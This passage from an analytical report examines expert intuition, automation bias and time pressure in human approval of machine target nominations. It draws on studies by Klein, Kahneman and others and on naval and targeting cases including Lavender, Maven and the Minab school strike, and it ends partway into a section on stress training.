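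*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire commander who chose a rescue method in under a minute by imagining each option in turn. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander first pictured using the standard harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason, and could not think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders can fasten from the back. He did not foresee that a belt made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat would be too loose for a slender woman. She slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realized only afterward that he could have used a rope.

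People can check their judgment at several points in this sequence by asking whether the cues fit the pattern, noticing that an expectation has failed, or finding a flaw in the imagined action. In the simplest version, though, they check deliberately only when something surprises them.

A fire officer directed water at the apparent source of a house fire, but it had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense," but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit together as he expected.

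Imagining the action is probably the least useful check for weapon approvals, because it assumes the person has already understood the situation. A captain can correctly foresee that a missile will destroy an aircraft and still be wrong about whose aircraft it is. The captain has to question the pattern or test an expectation to discover that mistake, as Rogers did when he waited for radar emissions.

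### How often experts decide by recognition

Klein and colleagues based the model on interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and the researchers identified 156 decisions in which an officer could have acted in more than one way. Officers made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute. In 127 cases (81%), they recognized the situation and acted on that recognition. They compared options in 18 cases, eight of which came from one fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had faced. In the other 11 cases, they had to invent a solution.

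Kaempf, Klein, Thordsen and Wolf published the main study of naval command in 1996. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993), an earlier report on the research, describes interviews with 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 incidents. The incidents included 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was happening. Klein reports that officers settled 87% of those 103 by matching features and 12% by building a story. In one story, an aircraft was flying erratically because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

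The researchers also examined 78 choices of action, most of them from real encounters with potentially hostile forces. Officers adopted 78% of these actions without deliberately evaluating them. They imagined carrying out the action in 18% of cases and compared options in 4%.

Recognition may have been narrower for naval commanders than for fire commanders. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that naval commanders chose 94% of their actions by recognizing which tactic applied, based on the rules of engagement. These commanders may largely have been recalling planned responses, whereas fire commanders rely on personal experience of what works. If so, the naval commanders' skill lay mostly in identifying the contact.

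### Weaknesses of the interviews

These figures depend on people's memories. Most of the fire incidents had happened within the previous year, but four were more than five years old. Someone who acted within seconds may not remember briefly considering an alternative. The interviewers tried to allow for this by asking first about rules and comparisons, and asking about other ways of deciding only if the officer described neither. But the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the researchers often had to infer the alternatives and sometimes suggested them. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same interview the same way.

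The researchers chose challenging or unusual incidents. This probably did not exaggerate how often officers rely on recognition, since unusual incidents should give people more reason to compare options. But it could make recognition look more reliable than it is if officers prefer to talk about incidents they handled well. Only five of the 32 incidents had a disappointing outcome.

A more basic limitation is that the studies measured how people decided, and Klein and colleagues say they were not concerned with whether the decisions were correct. An officer who used feature matching and mistook an airliner for a fighter would still have counted toward the 87%.

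### Whether the first idea is a good one

Klein and three colleagues tested the quality of chess players' first ideas by asking 16 players to think aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 possible moves (16%) worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas (64%) were among those 20. In another experiment, players had either about 2.6 minutes or about six seconds per move. Intermediate players made serious mistakes in 11% of moves with the longer limit and 25% with the shorter one, while the strongest players' rate stayed at 7% to 8%.

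Chess is an easy case for recognition because players see the whole board and every piece is what it appears to be. Morrison and colleagues report that officers in the Navy's simulator also relied mostly on matching features, and that some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. But the officers sometimes confused one contact with another, so an officer who knows exactly how an attacker behaves may still attribute that behavior to the wrong contact.

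Training officers to be more thorough does not necessarily improve their decisions. Klein cites a 1994 experiment in which Driskell, Salas and Hall trained experienced Navy officers to look through all the relevant information systematically and review it before deciding. This training led to worse performance than letting officers look only at what they needed, in any order.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

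Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which studies mental shortcuts and the errors they cause, are more skeptical of experts. As a young man, Daniel Kahneman, one of its founders, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, but results from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. A later pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, compared experts' judgments with the results of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

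In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an intuitive judgment deserves trust if the environment offers regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a newborn has a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Stock traders have no comparable cues to learn from, however long they work. Kahneman and Klein count both poker and warfare as regular environments, even though their outcomes are uncertain, because better moves reliably improve the chance of success.

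They also agree that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive, and they cannot tell by introspection whether an impression comes from skill.

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about how good an expert has to be. Naturalistic researchers like Klein compare professionals with the best of their peers, while Kahneman's tradition compares them with the best possible use of the same information. An officer could therefore outperform every novice and still do worse than a formula. Kahneman is more willing than Klein to replace judgment with formulas, and wrote on the website Edge that Klein is "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition." But both accept that formulas do better than people when cues are weak, and that formulas still need human supervision. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*,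 describe a consensus that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions.

Few professionals meet these conditions in everything they do, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise." For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. A captain or targeting officer may also be skilled at one part of an approval but not another, so each part needs its own test.

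### How regular the cues are

In air defense, the cues that identify a ballistic missile are very reliable, because almost nothing harmless moves as fast or along the same path. Cues to an aircraft's intent are much less reliable, since hostile and harmless aircraft can look alike. Cues can also become unreliable without the crew knowing, as missing IFF replies did on the Gettysburg.

Enemies also change their weapons and methods. Less than four months after the Red Sea fighting began, Navy commands were issuing new tactics based on Houthi attacks, Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks*. By March 2024 the Navy had also updated destroyers' software and was changing their crews' training, Eckstein reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*. Officers trained a year earlier had presumably learned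 patterns that were partly out of date.

Targeting on land combines tasks that rely on very different cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed photo interpreters among occupations with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly despite experience. Recognizing a missile launcher in an image resembles the photo interpreter's work, while working out who is inside a building or what they intend to do is closer to the analyst's. A supervisor who approves a strike may depend on both kinds of judgment and feel equally sure of them.

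Klein's own account also gives little support for approving a planned strike by recognition alone. He suggests that recognition suits experienced people who have little time and face changing conditions, and that comparing options makes more sense when people have ample time or must justify their choice to others.

### Practice and feedback

The fire officers had seen hundreds of house fires. Few naval officers can have had comparable experience of real attacks before October 19, 2023, when the Navy's Red Sea fight began with USS Carney (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack a year ago changed the Navy*). By the following March, attacks were testing destroyers at an "unprecedented rate" (Perez, 2024, *What Navy destroyers bring to the Red Sea fight*). Even on a ship that is attacked often, crew members take turns on watch, so each officer handles only some of the attacks.

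Exercises can make up for part of this. Kahneman and Klein count simulated and even imagined cases as practice, and an instructor can tell officers immediately what each contact was. But exercises can teach the wrong expectations. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common among hostile contacts as among harmless ones. If half the contacts in an exercise are hostile, a contact that shows the sign is hostile 91% of the time. If only one in 100 contacts on patrol is hostile, a contact that shows the sign there is hostile 9% of the time. An officer who learned the sign perfectly in exercises could therefore still trust it far too much on patrol.

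People in real operations see the right mix of contacts but often get poor feedback on their decisions. The table shows what they would probably learn after each kind of decision.

| Decision | On a warship | At a distant headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a hostile target | That the target is destroyed, but perhaps not where it was heading | That the target is destroyed, but perhaps not who was there |
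| Firing at a harmless target | The truth, if people were aboard, but perhaps nothing if it was a drone | Perhaps nothing, unless someone investigates on the ground |
| Holding fire at a hostile target | The truth, often within minutes | Perhaps nothing, or the truth much later |
| Holding fire at a harmless target | That it passed without attacking | Usually nothing |

A crew may not learn exactly what it shot at, even after a successful defense. In December 2023, USS Mason shot down an attack drone flying toward it, but officials were not sure the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this month*).

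On a warship, feedback is also more vivid for some mistakes than for others. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, as Ziezulewicz reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday*. Letting a missile get that close gives a crew a memorable reason to fire sooner next time, while a crew that destroys a harmless drone may never get a reason to wait longer.

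At a headquarters, missing feedback can make a supervisor's record look better than it is. Suppose a supervisor approves 100 strikes, five of them on the wrong target, and has a 20% chance of learning of each mistake. On average, the supervisor would learn of only one and appear to be right 99% of the time instead of 95%. The supervisor would also have a 33% chance of learning of none.

Feedback can even confirm a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor whose predictions of typhoid came true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands and infected them. In a milder case, if an aircraft turns away after a ship warns it, the crew may conclude that they deterred an attack, though a harmless pilot would also have good reason to turn away. If analysts count everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the results will seem to justify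 the approval no matter who was killed.

### A first engagement and repeated attacks

The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones during a ten-month deployment that included 40 days of combat (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). An officer who faces missiles night after night gets practice that most peacetime careers lack. That experience gives the officer better grounds for recognizing the next missile quickly, and may teach how long the crew can safely wait. Weeks of combat also bring fatigue, which could offset some of this advantage.

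An officer in a first engagement has learned only from exercises, and real contacts may not look like the simulated ones, so the officer's quick impression deserves less trust, however strong it feels. Unless the contact is obviously a missile, the officer has more reason to wait for another reading if the ship has time.

Repeated attacks mostly teach an officer what attackers look like. If one in 20 contacts of a certain kind is harmless, a crew has about a one-in-five chance of meeting 30 in a row that are all hostile. The officers could then reasonably feel that they know this kind of contact well, although they have never seen a harmless one. When a friendly jet or an airliner appears, they may mistake it for a missile or an attacker faster than a newcomer would. An officer with less combat experience who has practiced with airliners and returning jets could judge that contact better.

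## Judging a machine's target nomination in little time

When a machine nominates an aircraft or a building as a target, the supervisor sees the label "hostile" before the evidence, and so starts from that conclusion instead of from an unknown contact. A supervisor who is short of time has a strong reason to agree, because agreeing may take one press of a button, while checking means opening the images, finding out how old they are and looking for anything the machine missed.

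Checking can also give less protection than it seems. If the machine classified a truck as a launcher from one blurred image, and the supervisor looks at the same image with the word "launcher" beside it, the supervisor's agreement adds little independent evidence. A newer image, or a call to someone who knows the area, would add more but take longer.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to accept a wrong nomination, or to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. Researchers call the opposite mistake, unwarranted distrust, algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes case as an example, but they rely on the mistaken claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it.

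Agreeing with a machine that is usually right is not in itself a bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine is wrong in 10% of its nominations and supervisors catch 60% of those errors. Four wrong targets in every 100 nominations then get through. If a better machine is wrong in only 2% of its nominations, supervisors may trust it more and catch only 30% of its errors, but the number that get through still falls to 1.4 in every 100 nominations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people did miss more errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. The danger is that the machine may become less accurate when the enemy changes tactics, while supervisors trust it as much as before.

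To detect automation bias, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice. Otherwise they can't tell whether someone has become more willing to agree with any advice (similar to a shift in response bias) or has become worse at spotting bad advice.

### Why more time has opposite effects

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a course, using each student's details and a computer program's prediction. The researchers described the program as 85% accurate, but its predictions in the main part of the experiment were right only 58% of the time. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers deliberately reversed a correct prediction that a trained participant should have been able to question.

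Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. On the other cases they disagreed about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so the extra seconds apparently helped them spot bad advice rather than just making them more likely to disagree in general. The estimated gain over those 15 seconds was 15 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27.

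An experiment in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023) seems to contradict this. Participants did counting and spatial tasks, and saw the AI's recommendation only after giving their own answer. Those who had more time to reconsider were more likely to accept the recommendation.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that people under time pressure may stay close to the answer they started from, which would explain both results. Rastogi's participants started from the machine's answer and Cao's from their own, so haste would have led the first group to agree with the machine and the second to keep their own answers. If this is right, a hurried supervisor who sees the nomination first will accept too many bad ones, while one who has to form an opinion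 first may reject too many good ones.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants had two countdown clocks on the screen and others had none. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

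| When the recommendation appeared | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's first answer | 36% | 44% |

The rise in the first row fits the explanation that people stay close to where they started. The rise in the second row does not, because agreement should have fallen there, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The clocks also hurried people as they worked out their first answer, so they may have been less confident in it. Cao and colleagues controlled the time for each stage separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on the AI, while shortening the time to look at the problem had no consistent effect.

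Agreeing with the AI more often lowered participants' scores only slightly in this game. When the recommendation came first, their average score fell from 0.77 to 0.74 under time pressure, while the average for people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI was right often enough to make up for the extra mistakes, but in weapon approvals an average score can obscure the most harmful mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had the same 159 people play a puzzle game with and without a timer, and found no clear rise in agreement with bad advice when the timer was on. Once people had worked against the timer, they kept hurrying after it was removed. Supervisors who get used to approving quickly during an intense period might also keep hurrying when the pace slows, though a puzzle game is weak evidence for that.

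The participants in these experiments had no special expertise, faced no threat and were under mild pressure. Those playing the alien game could run past the 60-second clock without a penalty.

### Doctors with a clock running

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six health systems. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each case included a spoken report of about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 seconds after it ended to decide. They had no AI in some cases, an AI display that summarized the findings in others, and the summary plus recommendations in the rest. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

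Without AI, clinicians' final answers were right about 55% of the time. With recommendations, they were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on when the clinician settled on an answer. The summary alone did not clearly improve accuracy. How much the recommendations themselves contributed is uncertain, because they appeared only at the end of the report, and in 134 of 408 decisions the clinician had already moved on to the next case.

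The clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to the wrong answer in only two. They ended up agreeing with the recommendation in 34, but in 26 of those they had chosen the same answer before it appeared. An investigator who knew only that a doctor and a machine had made the same mistake could easily blame the machine for an error the doctor had made alone. An investigator could misjudge a supervisor's approval of a wrong target nomination in the same way.

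Every case in this experiment had a time limit, so the results don't show how the limit affected decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of that from an online experiment with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images.

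Researchers can measure the influence of such advice by dividing how far a person moved by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's advice and 1 means adopting it. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 50% and the pathologist's final estimate is 40%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report that the experts' average reliance, measured on a similar scale, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when time was short.

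The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The earlier paper also found that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it matched a mistake they had already made. Unexpectedly, this tendency seemed weaker under time pressure.

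The pathologists' modest increase in reliance is probably a better guide to how trained supervisors would behave than the jump from 41% to 59% in the alien game. But the pathologists were doing familiar work, and their only stressor was a timer.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

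In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 66.7% of cases. The laboratory participants identified 72% of the targets correctly on their own, but only 54% after the robot disagreed. They were more likely to reverse a decision to fire than a decision to spare the target.

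It was reasonable for participants to change their minds if they thought the robot was more accurate than they were. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the person should expect the robot to be right 78% of the time. But participants were wrong to assume the robot was competent, since it had described itself as fallible and nobody had told them how accurate it was. They also had little chance of finding out, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in six.

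The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, which may have made the task unpleasant. But participants were in no danger and had no time limit, so time pressure can't explain the reversals. Uncertainty is a better explanation, because participants who reversed their decisions had started out less confident (about 49 out of 100) than those who didn't (66).

In a small experiment described in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels had 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes, with or without AI advice. In scenarios that weighed enemy targets against harm to civilians, participants attacked 60% of the time. The researchers reported no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often they attacked.

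Participants felt slightly less responsible with AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 69 with the advice and 75 without it. The shorter deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71. These ratings don't measure how well participants decided, and Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether the deadline increased automation bias. They do describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

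### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

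In the published comparison, which uses the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk because the AI's advice was right in about half of those rounds. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

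Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no less prone to distrust. That figure is doubtful because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although they write that they counted only rounds in which it disagreed. With a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received advice in about 524 rounds, whether or not it contradicted them, and the researchers count 516. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

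The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's in one respect. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. But the experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding sensibly to a description, and a supervisor who does the same depends on its writer being honest and up to date.

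Training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would give. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. In addition, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The experiment used short time limits without any threat, and the cadets received a little course credit for taking part. The results are encouraging about future officers, but they don't show how those officers would treat a nomination while under attack.

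### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected fighters in Gaza as targets. The report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

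Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. Their footnote on this relies on a December 2024 Washington Post article, and they did not investigate it themselves, so it does not settle the dispute.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule that requires independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on it, and others may not have shared the habit one officer described. Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm from a recording that a voice is male, but hardly enough to find out whether the man is a fighter, unless someone else had already done that work.

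If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the main decision when they chose how much doubt to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that commanders allow strikes on anyone with at least an 80% chance of being a fighter. Of every 100 people who only just meet that standard, about 20 would not be fighters, even if every reviewer followed the rules carefully. Giving the reviewers more time would not prevent those deaths unless they also had better information or a stricter standard.

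### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine data and identify targets, played a large part in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that information which used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now took minutes, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent examining it.

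One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so there is no official account of who reviewed the school as a target or for how long.

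Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Even if a person approved the strike, they may not have had time to check the intelligence or any reason to doubt it.

The three reported causes would also need different remedies. A reviewer who trusts an old database entry may be relying too much on a machine, or on an analyst who recorded the building correctly years earlier. If somebody raised a warning and others ignored it, the information needed to stop the strike existed, and the problem was more like the one on the Gettysburg.

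### How much time 1,000 approvals leave

If one person at a time decides on 1,000 approvals over 24 hours, each target gets about 86 seconds. If seven reviewers are on duty around the clock and divide the targets, each target can get about ten minutes, which would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Nominations may also arrive in bursts, so the table includes a case in which half of them arrive within four hours.

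| Reviewers on duty | Time per target, spread evenly over the day | Time per target, if 500 arrive in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 9 minutes 36 seconds |

These figures are upper limits. Reviewers also spend time on nominations they refuse, so if they refuse a quarter, 1,000 approvals require about 1,333 reviews, and the single queue has 65 seconds for each. If every target needs two independent reviewers, the time halves. If seven people prepare the cases but one commander has to approve them all, the commander still has 86 seconds per target. That may be enough time to judge a clear summary, but not to find out what it omits.

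Examining targets before a war can leave reviewers more time for the rest. Suppose analysts had carefully examined 800 of the 1,000 targets beforehand. A single reviewer could then give the other 200 about seven minutes each, as long as the 800 needed no further attention. But buildings change use, and people move. A file that took an analyst days to prepare can be wrong by the time of the strike, which may be what happened at Minab. Checking the date of the latest image could take a few seconds and prevent a mistake that a reviewer would miss in ten minutes with the old file.

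Staff numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing what the staff did. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If most of the 2,000 were collecting and copying data, a machine could do that work without reducing anyone's time for judgment, but if many were checking one another's conclusions, the faster process may have lost those checks.

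Striking 1,000 targets in a day does not prove that supervisors approved them hastily. Investigators would need to know how many people reviewed the nominations, how much of the work was done beforehand and how long each review took. Software could record when a reviewer opened a nomination, which images they looked at and when they approved it. Investigators would still have to interpret these times carefully, because a 15-second approval could be a careless glance or the last step of an hour's work by someone else.

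## What stress training and better displays achieve

Armed forces can't control how fast an enemy attacks, but they can train supervisors and improve their displays. The US Navy tried to do both in Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that ran through the 1990s. Two disasters prompted it. As Hutchins and colleagues describe them, the commander of USS Stark did not fire at an approaching aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the captain of the Vincennes shot down a harmless one. Greater readiness to fire might have prevented the first disaster but would have made the second kind more likely, so the program had to help crews tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones under stress.

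### The three phases of stress-exposure training

Stress-exposure training grew out of stress inoculation training, which therapists developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) describes three phases. Trainees first learn what stress is and how it affects people. They then learn and rehearse skills for handling it, such as relaxing or replacing unhelpful thoughts. Finally, they use those skills in increasingly realistic conditions.

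The psychologists Nehemia Friedland and Giora Keinan proposed a similar sequence for people who also have to learn a task. Trainees learn the task without stress, then practice coping with a stressor by itself, and only then do the task under stress. One reason to add stress late is that stress reduces working memory, which beginners need for steps that experienced people carry out automatically. Another is that trainees who fail repeatedly may stop believing they can cope, which would make the same stressor more stressful.

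Experiencing stress without practicing the task is not enough. In *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, Low, Sandercock and colleagues describe an experiment in which dart players who had practiced under pressure kept up their performance in a later high-pressure test, while players who had only been exposed to pressure did worse. They also found that novices benefited from practicing under pressure, and they suggest that people may not need to master a skill before practicing it under pressure. This is weak evidence against teaching a complicated job calmly first, because the novices had only one session each and many of the sports studies used simple tasks such as golf putting.

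### Feeling calmer and performing better

Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation training with 1,837 participants. The table shows the average correlation between training and each outcome. The last column converts this correlation into the share of untrained people that the average trained person would do better than, assuming groups of equal size and normally distributed scores.

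| Outcome | Comparisons | Correlation | Untrained people outdone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the particular task | 19 | 0.51 | 88% |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 79% |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 | 73% |

Stress training has a worthwhile benefit for performance, but this finding rests on fewer comparisons than the other benefits, and only one of those comparisons took place outside a laboratory. Many of the studies concerned fears such as taking tests or speaking in public. However, 17 of the 37 studies were dissertations, which makes it less likely that the average benefit is high only because journals rejected disappointing results.

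The methods that reduced anxiety most did not always improve performance most. Imagining the stressful situation had a larger effect on task anxiety than acting it out (0.61 against 0.27), but acting it out had a larger effect on performance (0.48 against 0.16). Extra sessions reduced anxiety further without further improving performance. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, found that relaxation training makes people feel less anxious, but had too little evidence to tell whether it helps them perform. A navy that judged its training by how calm officers felt afterward could therefore choose a method that does less for performance.

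Training improved performance more in smaller classes, although larger classes did more to reduce anxiety about the task. The formula that Saunders and colleagues fitted to the results predicts no gain in performance for a class of 15, but eleven comparisons are too few for much confidence in that number.

### Carrying the benefit into a new situation

A crew can't practice with every stressor it may meet. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested people on a laboratory task under stress, gave them training designed for that task and stressor, and tested them again. They then tested them with a new stressor and a new task, and the benefits of the training remained. However, the new conditions were also in a laboratory, and they differed from the old ones much less than a missile attack differs from a drill.

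McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested people in a real aircraft. Thirty people who had never flown first learned to make turns in a simulator using only the instruments. Half of them put a foot in ice water for five minutes while the experimenters told them to breathe normally, focus on the task and pay close attention to the flight readings. They then practiced in the simulator for ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The other half had the same amount of practice without the ice water or the advice.

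After a short break, everyone flew a small plane for 15 minutes, making ten turns with the outside view blocked. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly and got better ratings from instructors who did not know which training anyone had received. The type of training accounted for about a fifth of the variation between participants on each measure.

The trained group did not report less stress than the other group. An earlier experiment by McClernon used ice water as the stressor in both the training and the test, and there training had reduced reported stress as well. People may therefore get used to a particular stressor, but they can also learn to work well under a different one without feeling any calmer.

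The experiment can't show how much the ice water contributed, because only the ice-water group received the advice. Being told to watch the flight readings could improve someone's flying without any stress training. The test also came almost immediately after the training, and keeping a plane steady is a different skill from judging another pilot's intentions.

### Practice under pressure in sport and policing

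Low and colleagues pooled 14 later studies, ten in sport and four in policing, with 394 participants. In each, one group practiced a skill under pressure, for instance with money at stake, a coach watching or an opponent firing back. Where possible, Low and colleagues compared this group with people who had practiced as much under low pressure. Those who had trained under pressure performed 0.85 standard deviations better in a later high-pressure test, or 0.67 without one study of police trainees that had an unusually large effect. The second figure is close to the roughly 0.6 implied by the correlation in the earlier analysis.

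More sessions did not clearly help. The three studies with more than five sessions had an average benefit of 0.42, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from harmful to very large.

All four police studies trained shooting skills, but hitting a suspect is a different skill from deciding whether to shoot. In the follow-up to the cannon experiment, three weeks of training did not stop threat from causing mistaken shootings. The tests also used the same kind of pressure as the training. Only one of the 14 studies tested people again after a delay, and none followed police officers into real confrontations. None of the stress-training studies described here followed trainees into combat.

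Research on other kinds of training suggests that the benefits of stress training could fade before a crew needs them. Practicing a skill beyond the point of mastery helps people remember it, but Driskell and Mullen found that this extra benefit disappears after about five or six weeks. They recommend retraining every three or four weeks. If the effects of stress training fade at a similar rate, a course before a ten-month deployment would do little for a crew by the end.

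### Training teams to coordinate

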